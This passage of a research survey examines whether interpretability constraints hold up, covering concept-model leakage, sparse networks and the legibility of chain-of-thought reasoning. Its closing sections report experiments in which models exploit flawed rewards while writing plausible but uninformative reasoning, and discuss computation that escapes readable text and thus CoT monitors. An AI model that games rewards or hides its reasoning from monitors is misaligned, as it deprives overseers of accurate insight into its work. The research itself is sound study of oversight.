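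Their third task was to predict, from six scores of organ failure, whether intensive-care patients would recover. An ordinary network was right 92.7% of the time and the hard model 82.7%, so the patient records contained plenty of useful information that the concepts left out. Yet the joint model at λ = 0.1 reached only 83.7%. Useful information and a way to carry it that added little to the loss were apparently not enough to raise accuracy much, perhaps because training did not find the bypass.

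Missing concepts increase leakage fairly consistently. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, they detected more leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo added groups of bird attributes back, leakage fell. Makonnen and colleagues also got generally higher leakage estimates with 50 concepts than with 200, but they constructed the soft values themselves, so that result is more about the measure than about how trained models behave.

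A model can also leak when the concepts are sufficient but the final predictor is too simple to use them. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) studies models with a separate channel around the concepts and gives the example of an answer that is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule, so a final predictor that only adds up weighted concepts needs other information. Parisini and colleagues tested the same problem in models without a separate channel. When they kept this kind of predictor and made the correct rule more complicated, leakage rose in 7 of 9 kinds of model. Stronger concept supervision usually did not make up for it.

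Of these results, this comparison comes closest to testing difficulty in the sense of needing more computation. But the harder rule applied to a whole dataset, so the comparison is between tasks and doesn't show that a single model leaks more on its harder inputs.

A model can have a low leakage score without being readable. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four architectures, with one training run each. One of them, the ECBM, scored close to zero because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. The scores only measure leakage through the concept values, so they can't detect information that reaches the answer by another route.

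### Which inputs leak

To find where leakage occurs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fitted a decision tree to the hard (yes-or-no) concepts. Each path through the tree ends in a group of inputs that the hard concepts can't separate any further. The researchers then let the tree split these groups further using the soft values, keeping the same minimum group size. If a group splits, the soft values must contain information that the hard concepts did not.

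They applied this to the digits 6, 8 and 9, with length, thickness and width as the concepts, and the tree had 15 paths. With a sequentially trained concept predictor, three of the groups split further, and the largest gain in accuracy was from 44.9% to 57.7%. With joint training, six groups split and the gains were much larger. Accuracy rose from 52.6% to 90.7% in one group and from 39.2% to 82.0% in another.

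All six of those groups had a hard-concept accuracy below 60%. None of the four groups above 60% split, and two of those four were already at 92% and 99%. So leakage was concentrated where accuracy on the named concepts was low, as selective washing out predicts. Even so, five other groups below 60% did not split under joint training.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, when the hard concepts already classify a group almost perfectly, there is almost no room for improvement, so the method could hardly have found leakage there. Second, the groups differ in how much the concepts leave out, which is one kind of difficulty, but nobody ranked the digits by how hard they are to recognise. An ordinary network easily recognises a handwritten 6, which is difficult here only because length, thickness and width are poor ways to tell it from a 9.

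The task loss shaped the concept values only in the joint model, so comparing joint with sequential training suggests that the task loss increases leakage where the concepts are insufficient. The comparison can't show that the interpretability term causes the pattern, which would require the same breakdown by group at several values of λ.

### Two older routes around the readable part

This problem predates the work on leakage and does not depend on decimals. Neural module networks answer a question by chaining small networks with named jobs, such as "find" and "count", so in principle a reader can follow the chain. But if training rewards only the final answer, a module called "find" can do part of the counting, and the next module can learn to use the result. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian et al., 2020) compared the modules' outputs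 with what their names implied and found that the two often did not match.

The other route affects models that explain an answer by selecting a small part of the input. For example, one network, the selector, picks a few words or punctuation marks from a film review, and a second network, the predictor, must judge from those alone whether the review is positive or negative. If the two train together, the selector can work out the verdict itself and pass it on as a code, choosing a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. The selection is short enough to satisfy the interpretability term, and the predictor's verdict does depend on it, but it doesn't explain the verdict. Jethani and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training the two networks together allows this kind of encoding.

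Both results establish that a readable structure can carry information its labels don't describe. Neither ties this to hard inputs.

### Is some leakage necessary?

If the named concepts leave out something the answer depends on, a model without leakage can't be fully accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is normal, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. On this view, trying to eliminate leakage makes concept models impractical, and researchers should aim for "benign leakage" instead.

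Benign leakage has two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the model's representation holds all the information about the answer that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation means that each concept's contribution to the answer is contained in the component that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds another term to the loss, which is the task loss computed with all the predicted concepts replaced by their true values.

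The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 attributes. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with the new term, identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two predicted the attributes about equally well, and the leaky model also responded well when the researcher corrected its concepts. For each species, the five most influential inputs to the leaky model's final predictor included on average 4.3 of the leak-free model's top five, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point.

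These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins a person's ability to correct a model, but they are less convincing about explanation. Given the gap in accuracy, the leaky model was right and the leak-free model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. The 22 attributes probably don't account for most of those answers, but a user sees the same kind of list for every bird. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct the leaky model's reasoning, but replies that a leak-free model also explains the task only partially and is much less accurate. That is true of the task, but a leak-free model's answers follow from its concepts, so when one is wrong, a user can see why. A partial explanation would be easier to accept if users knew which answers it covered, but they can't learn that from average weights.

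Leakage also occurs when accuracy doesn't require it. In the experiment with three-dimensional shapes, the concepts were sufficient and both models got every answer right, so the leakage at λ = 0.01 didn't improve accuracy.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, but replacing a wrong concept value with the right one increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. Changing the concept can change how the final predictor uses the unnamed values, so the correction may move the errors elsewhere instead of removing them.

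They also compared correcting every concept with correcting only a few, as a busy doctor would. The extra loss term reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting a few, though adding a penalty for each harmful step helped substantially. Harm was also associated with less complete concept sets, which are the cases leakage is supposed to help with.

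## Can a penalty be strong enough to matter without ruining performance?

Concept models need labels, and nobody has a list of all the concepts that a language model uses to predict text. Sparsity constraints need no labels. They require that few of a network's units be active at once, or that few of the connections between them be nonzero, and the network learns the concepts during training. Researchers have imposed sparsity on language models through both soft constraints and hard limits, so it is a good test of whether any setting makes a model readable without making it perform much worse.

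### Why sparse parts should be easier to read

Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and anyone who wants to know what it does has to follow all of those connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections each.

One neuron can also have several meanings, in which case it is called polysemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, to paws and to the fronts of cars. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can use more features (properties of the input worth representing) than it has neurons by storing each feature as a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap. This causes errors only when overlapping features occur together, which is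 uncommon if each feature is rare. A small network can therefore do roughly the work of a larger one.

If the hypothesis is right, polysemantic neurons lower the task loss, so removing them raises it. An ordinary network already has some incentive to give a feature its own neuron, but Elhage and colleagues expect large enough gains from sharing neurons to outweigh that incentive. A sparsity requirement strengthens the incentive by penalizing or ruling out patterns that use many neurons.

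### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked on the MLP layers of a language model, which process each token separately. They replaced the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output, with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. A pattern that uses one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). There is no λ because the change is in the architecture, not the loss, but the pressure is still soft because the spread-out pattern shrinks without disappearing.

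On its own, the new function made neurons much more readable but cut performance to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, restored performance. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters did as well as ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at the text on which a neuron was most active, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons in a sample of 60.

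Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that LayerNorm had let superposition back in, even though the model had seemed to become more readable without losing performance. LayerNorm gives the same output if all its inputs shrink by the same factor. So when softmax shrinks a whole pattern spread across many neurons, LayerNorm enlarges it again before the next layer receives it. The researchers had inspected the neurons before that step, where the pattern was small and easy to overlook. In an informal, unblinded check, one of them then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it.

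If they are right, LayerNorm provided a way around the constraint that the readability measure missed, much as concept accuracy misses information carried in the decimals. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly that performance recovered once superposition was possible again. In a later note, Elhage and colleagues say they have become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, especially when the model's design favours tidy ones.

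They suggest that the bypass depends on the input. Spread-out features would have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is active, because a strong single neuron dominates its layer. The model would then be readable only on inputs that activate a single-neuron feature. That resembles selective washing out, but the experiments did not test whether inputs without such a feature are harder.

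### Forcing most connections to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code under two hard constraints. They made the weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection, sparse by setting all but the largest in each matrix to zero after every training step. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They also allowed at most about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

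They measured readability by circuit size. For each of 20 handwritten tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. In one task, the model must close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, carries the type to the end of the string. Averaged across tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model (one without forced zeros) that predicted code equally well.

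One circuit also led to a correct prediction about the model's mistakes. The circuit recognises nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

The constraint is clearly strong enough to matter, but it makes models much less efficient. With the total number of parameters held fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted code better. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense models of comparable ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable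 beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as still a challenge.

The 16-fold difference comes from circuits for easy computation, so it doesn't show how readable the models are when the computation is hard. Gao and colleagues chose simple, unambiguous tasks, and the three circuits they interpreted by hand were ones that looked simple. On more complex tasks, a single concept often still involved several nodes that also did other work. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted, and Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

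Training can't relax this constraint for hard inputs, because the model uses the same weights for every input. The model can still be harder to read on some inputs than on others. A hard input may depend on many more of the surviving connections than an easy one does. A neuron's exact value can also carry information beyond whether the neuron is on or off, and Gao and colleagues found neurons whose values do.

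### Whether the small circuits describe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a replication on three natural-language tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the tasks, and the difference was weaker and less consistent on the third. But the method used to find circuits could also find them for behaviour the model had no reason to learn. In one nonsense task, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy on this task, compared with about 10 for a sensible version that used "he" and "she".

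Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The search for circuits used only sentences in which the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. That shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were always wrong.

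LayerNorm again made results look better than they were. Removing most of the network makes its final values smaller, and LayerNorm scales them up, so a small circuit has more influence than it had in the full model. When the author held the scaling at its original level, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. The post concludes that the search method is flawed, but this may not be true of sparse training itself. The replication also set removed units to zero instead of their average, which the author thinks may have made the circuits less faithful.

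Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without the circuit search or the handpicked tasks. They set one weight at a time to zero and found where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of nonzero weights had a rule that reliably held up. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart.

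This is better evidence that sparsity makes a model more readable, because it covers text like the model's training data, not just 20 easy tasks. It also means about 85% of the nonzero weights in the better model have no reliable short description. A rule's score is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show whether the unexplained weights matter most on hard tokens.

### Soft penalties and hard limits compared

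*Training for Interpretability* is an essay about a small experiment that compares the two approaches in a model of about 30 million parameters, trained on a collection of synthetic children's stories called TinyStories. It measures performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so lower is better. The ordinary model's perplexity was 19.8. Polysemanticity is a score for how many kinds of context activate a neuron.

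| Constraint | Change in perplexity | Change in polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on activations, λ = 0.001 | +3 | −5% |
| Penalty on correlated neurons, λ = 0.01 | +1.5 | +15% |
| Penalty on polysemanticity itself, λ = 0.001 | +0.5 | −20% |
| Hard limit: only the 10% most active neurons stay on | +0.7 | −30% |

The L1 penalty added about 0.14 nats to the task loss for almost no benefit, while the hard limit added about 0.03 nats and had the largest effect. According to the essay, this is because L1 lowers all neurons' activations, while a hard limit makes neurons compete, so each has to respond strongly to something in particular. But a soft penalty on polysemanticity itself did fairly well at λ = 0.001, though it made the model collapse at λ = 0.1. The essay also claims that penalties below 0.001 had no effect, but it lists no runs with such values. These are preliminary results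 from a very small model.

Gao and colleagues compared a soft penalty on the number of nonzero weights with their hard limit on a toy language task. The penalty gave a slightly higher task loss at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, all the weights often went to zero and the model stopped learning, so the researchers had to stop the penalty from rewarding sparsity beyond a set point.

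A hard limit on active neurons seems to harm performance less than one on weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, with at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active on any token. To score a neuron, a language model described the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether it was active on other text. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, against 60.5% for a dense model with the same task loss and 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from a fit to 35 models that going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires MLP layers only 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Because the limit applies to each token, a hard token can't activate more neurons than an easy one. However, the stories are very simple, and the score is weighted towards strong activations,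 a weakness that Elhage and colleagues later recognised in their own measure.

A soft constraint has also worked in a much larger model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion parameters to use fewer attention connections between tokens. They set a limit on the task loss, and training automatically strengthened the sparsity penalty while the loss stayed below that limit. The 7-billion-parameter model kept 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29 nats. Circuits for the tasks they tested had up to 100 times fewer connections.

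This is the clearest example of a soft constraint that had a large effect with little loss of performance. The constraint applies only to attention, though, and Elhage and colleagues consider the MLP layers the main obstacle to interpreting language models. The loss limit and the sparsity figure are also averages. The number of connections can vary between contexts, which Draye and colleagues consider an advantage, so hard inputs may use many more connections than easy ones.

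### The dispute over guessing the right constraint

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has argued on LessWrong that training for interpretability is unlikely to work. In his view, the world divides into parts in a particular way, and a network trained on it learns that division. An engineer who imposes decision trees or an L1 penalty is guessing what the division is. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city, then trying to fix it with tweaks. If the design fails, the engineer learns little except that the guess was wrong. He agrees that the world contains a lot of sparse structure, but says that this doesn't justify any specific penalty on any specific part of a network.

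In the TinyStories experiment, the penalty on correlated neurons reduced their correlation by about 40%, as intended, but the neurons became more polysemantic.

One commenter argued that a light penalty leaves the model about as messy as before, while a heavy one takes away the flexibility that makes deep learning work. The commenter cited weight sparsity, which takes 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They thought that a useful setting in between might exist, and that a constraint that matched the world's real structure could even improve performance.

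Leo Gao, first author of the weight-sparse paper, replied that the evidence already rules out the strongest version of Wentworth's view. Sparse autoencoders rely on the crude guess that few features are active at a time, yet Gao argues that the features they find are closer to real concepts than neurons are. He says that requiring sparse connections, another crude guess, allows simple circuits where researchers previously needed a huge tangle of autoencoder features. He also called the compute figure quite pessimistic, because his team had concentrated on making the method work at all. He doesn't expect the method to match ordinary training, but he thinks an interpretable model 100 times behind the frontier would still be very valuable.

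Gao is right that crude constraints can help. The test of individual weights favours sparse models by a wide margin and doesn't depend on the flawed circuit search. It is less certain that the resulting units are close to real concepts, since most nonzero weights still have no short description. The attention result shows that a penalty can be useful without ruining performance in at least one part of a model. Gao may well be right that better engineering would make sparse models more efficient, but his own paper argues that they can't become as efficient as dense ones on any hardware.

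If Gao's approach is getting closer to the right structure, adding constraints should increase the share of explained weights at the same task loss, and the constraints should be less of a handicap for larger models. If Wentworth is right, that share should level off, and different constraints should produce different units that look equally tidy. The small gain from softmax linear units at 64 layers fits Wentworth's view, but a difference of five neurons is weak evidence.

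The exchange is about models as a whole, so those observations would not settle whether readability fails on hard inputs. The commenter's light penalty loses its effect on all inputs, but a moderate penalty could still lose its effect only on hard ones.

Gao and colleagues found that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models, so a dense model's loss could rank tokens by difficulty independently of the sparse model. To separate the two cases, researchers could repeat the test of individual weights at each level of difficulty, in models with different degrees of sparsity. They would have to exclude tokens that have a high loss only because nothing in the text predicts them. If washing out is uniform, few weights would be explained at any level of difficulty. If it is selective, stronger sparsity should first make the model readable on easy tokens, while the computation behind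 hard ones stays unexplained.

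## Do hard problems push reasoning out of readable text or into it?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is the readable route in such a model because it is mostly in ordinary language. The bypass is computation that takes place in the activations, the internal values that one layer passes to the next, and never appears in the text. The text can also carry information that a reader misses, much as a concept's decimals can, if the model writes tokens that help it reach the answer but mean nothing to a person.

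One prediction is that hard problems push reasoning out of readable text. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in plain language, so the text would drift away from it. The drift would be worst on hard problems, where an odd but useful way of writing can make the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. The opposite prediction is that hard problems keep reasoning in the text. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can do before it produces the next token, so it has to write out its reasoning when a problem needs more steps.

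### When only the answer earns a reward

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained this way immediately after it had learned to predict text. It was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

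In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for when in training language mixing begins. On Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, a model that had only learned to predict text switched languages in 14.8% of its answers. A version further trained on answers that people had written or preferred switched in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model from the same family that had also been through reinforcement learning for correct answers, switched in 77.4%. In another model, mixing increased steadily during reinforcement learning. Attempts that mixed languages earned more reward than other attempts at the same question, so training reinforced them whether or not the model was aiming to be unreadable.

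A switch into English is a mild form of drift, but stranger text can also appear. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a write-up of a student-style research project, describes training smaller models derived from DeepSeek's R1 on mathematics. Several set-ups, especially those with a high sampling temperature (which makes the choice of each token more random), produced nonsensical tokens alongside high accuracy. The results don't show that the nonsense helped the models answer correctly.

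*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on a single hard problem, the features that had grown most corresponded to wordy connecting phrases. The same features weakened after training on an easy or a medium problem. Training on a hard problem therefore made the model's answers longer without doing much for the features used to solve problems. The filler is readable but gives a reader little information. The experiment varied the difficulty of the training problem, so it doesn't show whether a trained model writes more filler when given a hard question.

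### A reward for staying in one language

DeepSeek-AI's next model, R1, started from thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Its reinforcement learning also included a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

This share is added directly to the reward for the answer, which makes it a soft constraint. The threshold rule applies to it with reward in place of loss. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point. Writing a tenth of the words in another language lowers the reward by 0.1 points, so it increases the expected total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. No wording can do that on a problem the model already gets right 97% of the time, but a different wording might on one it gets right 40% of the time.

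DeepSeek-AI measured how the reward affected performance by training with and without it. With the reward, results in mathematics were about the same and results in coding were slightly worse. The company kept the reward because people prefer readable reasoning. The comparison gives only averages, so it can't show whether the remaining lapses occurred on hard problems.

When Li and colleagues tested the finished models, R1 switched languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems and R1-Zero on only 10.9%. Yet just 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. The reward is based on word counts, so a short English phrase in a long Chinese chain barely lowers it. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues also suspect that R1-Zero switched so rarely because their tests always chose the most probable next token.

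Li and colleagues also imposed a hard constraint by blocking every English token while QwQ-32B-Preview worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500 but rose on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. They explain the rise by saying that the model reasons better about such problems in Chinese but, when unconstrained, still switches to English out of habit. The model had already learned to mix languages before they imposed the constraint, so one trained under it from the start might lose less accuracy on MATH500.

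### Language mixing at different levels of difficulty

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave models puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They ranked the puzzles' difficulty by the number of characters, from two to eight, so the ranking did not depend on the models. They then identified the language of each line of reasoning and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero if all the lines are in the same language and rises as they are split more evenly among several.

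Across twelve models and six languages, entropy mostly rose with the number of characters. It also rose with the level of mathematics. For the largest model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output), it was 0.11 on elementary, 0.32 on high-school and 0.39 on college questions. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question. Part of the increase may come from length, since a longer chain has more opportunities to switch. But Li and colleagues still found slightly more switches per token in longer chains, which harder problems tended to produce.

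Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models which language to reason in and then checked whether they did. The benchmark has four levels, from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad problems. One of the smaller distilled models, with 7 billion parameters, mostly obeyed at the lowest level and then stopped almost completely in five of the eight languages. These are its results for three of them:

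| Language | Reasoned in it: lowest level | Reasoned in it: second level | Answers right: lowest level | Answers right: second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The pattern looks just like selective washing out. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, was asked to reason in Arabic but did not do so at any difficulty level, which looks like uniform washing out. Difficulty alone need not cause washing out. Phi-4-mini-reasoning reasoned in English throughout, even as its accuracy fell from 94% to 14%.

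But the trade-off behind the threshold rule probably doesn't explain this. A model weighing accuracy against the requested language should have given up Swahili on the easy problems too, because it got only 4.5% of them right in Swahili and had plenty to gain from switching. The request was also an instruction in the prompt, with no penalty attached in training. Perhaps long reasoning drifts towards the language that dominated the training text. These results are good evidence that compliance can collapse as difficulty rises, but they reveal little about the effect of an interpretability term.

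How legible a text is depends on its reader as well as its language. Switching from Bengali to English makes the reasoning harder to follow for a Bengali reader, but may well make it easier for an engineer who reads only English.

### Can a weaker reader use the reasoning?

Other studies score legibility more directly. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose asked an AI judge to look for meaningless text. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used prover-verifier games, in which a weak model, the verifier, must learn to reject misleading answers from a strong model, the prover. A text counts as legible to the extent that the verifier succeeds.

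In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether a small model could build on a strong model's reasoning. They cut off the reasoning at many points and asked the small model to finish the problem from there. If the small model often succeeds, the text must have spelled out steps that the small model could not have supplied itself. They scored about 84,000 reasoning chains from 12 models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions.

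More accurate models tended to score slightly lower on this measure of legibility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, answered 81% of the questions correctly and came 11th of 12 on legibility. GPT-OSS-20B, the second most accurate at 76%, came 9th. Strong models may skip steps that weak ones need. But the trend has clear exceptions, since Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate at 70% each, came first and third. The models also differ in size, training and style, so the correlation can't show that training for accuracy lowered legibility.

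The study can't test the prediction about hard problems either. To make the comparison fair, Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had answered correctly, which leaves out the ones where strong models struggle.

### Why a long problem has to be written out

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction rearranges them in one of the 60 ways that an even number of swaps can produce. The task is to find where the cups end up after n instructions. This is easy with pen and paper, because you can write down the arrangement after each instruction and only have to think about one instruction at a time.

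Without writing anything down, a network could combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, repeatedly. Eight instructions would take three rounds and 128 would take seven. Whatever method the network uses, the number of rounds grows with the number of instructions, but the number of layers is fixed. Writing a token removes this limit because the model reads the token back in and starts again from the first layer.

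*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into theorems about transformers, the standard design for language models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can reach on it. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is such a circuit. If someone replaces its chain of thought with filler, or with a copy of the question, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, no matter how it was trained. A model that scores 95% on a task with a ceiling of 30% must lose at least 65 percentage points under either replacement. For the cups, the ceiling falls to chance, 1 in 60, once the list of instructions is long enough.

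The argument covers only inputs that are hard because each step needs the result of the one before. Length alone does not make a problem serial in this way. Counting the yes votes in a long list needs very little depth, because the additions can happen in parallel. A question can also be hard because it depends on an obscure fact, which writing out more steps won't supply.

In experiments on tasks of this type, four-layer transformers that learned to write the running result after each step solved problems of every length from 8 to 128. Their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this chain of written results. Transformers trained without a chain did well on short inputs but failed on long ones, and those with more layers stayed accurate on longer inputs. Among models trained to write a set number of steps, only those that wrote one step per instruction solved the task.

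He and colleagues then erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500 and AIME problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, so no model can have scored above 48% without its chain. Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks, and the theorems don't determine how long a problem must be before a particular model runs out of layers. The models also had little training in answering without a chain, which may explain some of the loss, rather than a limit on silent computation.

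Where written steps work better than silent ones, g(x) is negative and the task loss itself favours readable reasoning. By this argument, long serial problems should show the opposite of selective washing out, because more of the computation has to pass through the text as the problems get harder.

### How much fits between two tokens?

The limit depends on the architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it as the longest run of computation between two points that people can read. The paper counts one step for adding or multiplying two numbers, and log₂ n steps for adding n numbers, because pairs can be added in parallel. In an ordinary language model, each written token is a readable point.

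For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound at maximum text length ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Each step is a single arithmetic operation, so these figures correspond to far fewer steps of reasoning. For the largest model, doubling the text length adds only 20 steps. A trained model may use far fewer steps than its architecture permits.

Internal loops can make the longest unreadable path much longer. Suppose a model has 50 layers and processes 10,000 tokens. In a standard transformer, the longest unreadable path goes through the 50 layers once. A recurrent network also passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a path can move up through the layers and along the text, for a total of about 10,050 moves. Some researchers have proposed feeding the model's final internal state back in as its next "thought" without turning it into a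 word. With 10,000 such thoughts, a path could go through all 50 layers each time, or 500,000 layers in total. If nobody can read the thoughts, the reasoning for a long serial problem no longer has to appear in the text.

How opaque a model counts as depends heavily on whether people can read its intermediate states. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a language model that revises its text over repeated passes. The estimated bound on the model's opaque computation is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the state passed between revisions is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable.

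A model with more room for silent reasoning may not use it on hard inputs. Graves's network, which chose its own number of steps, did use more steps on harder inputs. If looped reasoning models do the same, they would do the most unreadable computation on the hardest problems, and the second prediction would fail for them. But Graves's network predicts single characters, so its behavior is weak evidence about models that solve mathematics problems.

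### Text that reads well and reveals little

A chain of thought can be fluent and still be of little use for predicting the model's output. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, given the question. It is zero if reading the chain of thought doesn't help predict the output once the question is known.

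They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a set of hard mathematics problems, any negative number earned as much reward as the correct answer. In the other, the model had to translate a theorem into the formal language Lean, and any statement with valid syntax earned the reward, even an empty one. On both sets, training on this reward alone, which did not depend on the reasoning, reduced the mutual information. The models wrote what looked like real reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw.

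The remedy was an information reward. For each question, the model writes 16 chains, each with its own output. The reward is based on

ln(probability of the output given its own chain) − ln(average probability of that output over all 16 chains)

If an output has a probability of 0.8 given its own chain and 0.2 on average, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. The researchers divide this by the length of the output, scale it and cap it. When all 16 chains lead to the same answer, as they often will on an easy question, the difference is about zero. So, unlike a penalty that is equally strong on every input, the reward acts mainly on questions where the model's answers vary, which probably include many of the hard ones.

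With the information reward, the chains stayed informative on both task sets. But in these runs the researchers also used a second reward, for reasoning that another model judged to be honest, so the runs don't show what the information reward would do when combined with only the task reward.

An AI judge also scored the finished models from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

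| Reward | Mathematics: legibility | Mathematics: coverage | Lean: legibility | Lean: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.97 | 2.13 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| Task and judged honesty | 3.95 | 3.27 | 4.00 | 0.97 |
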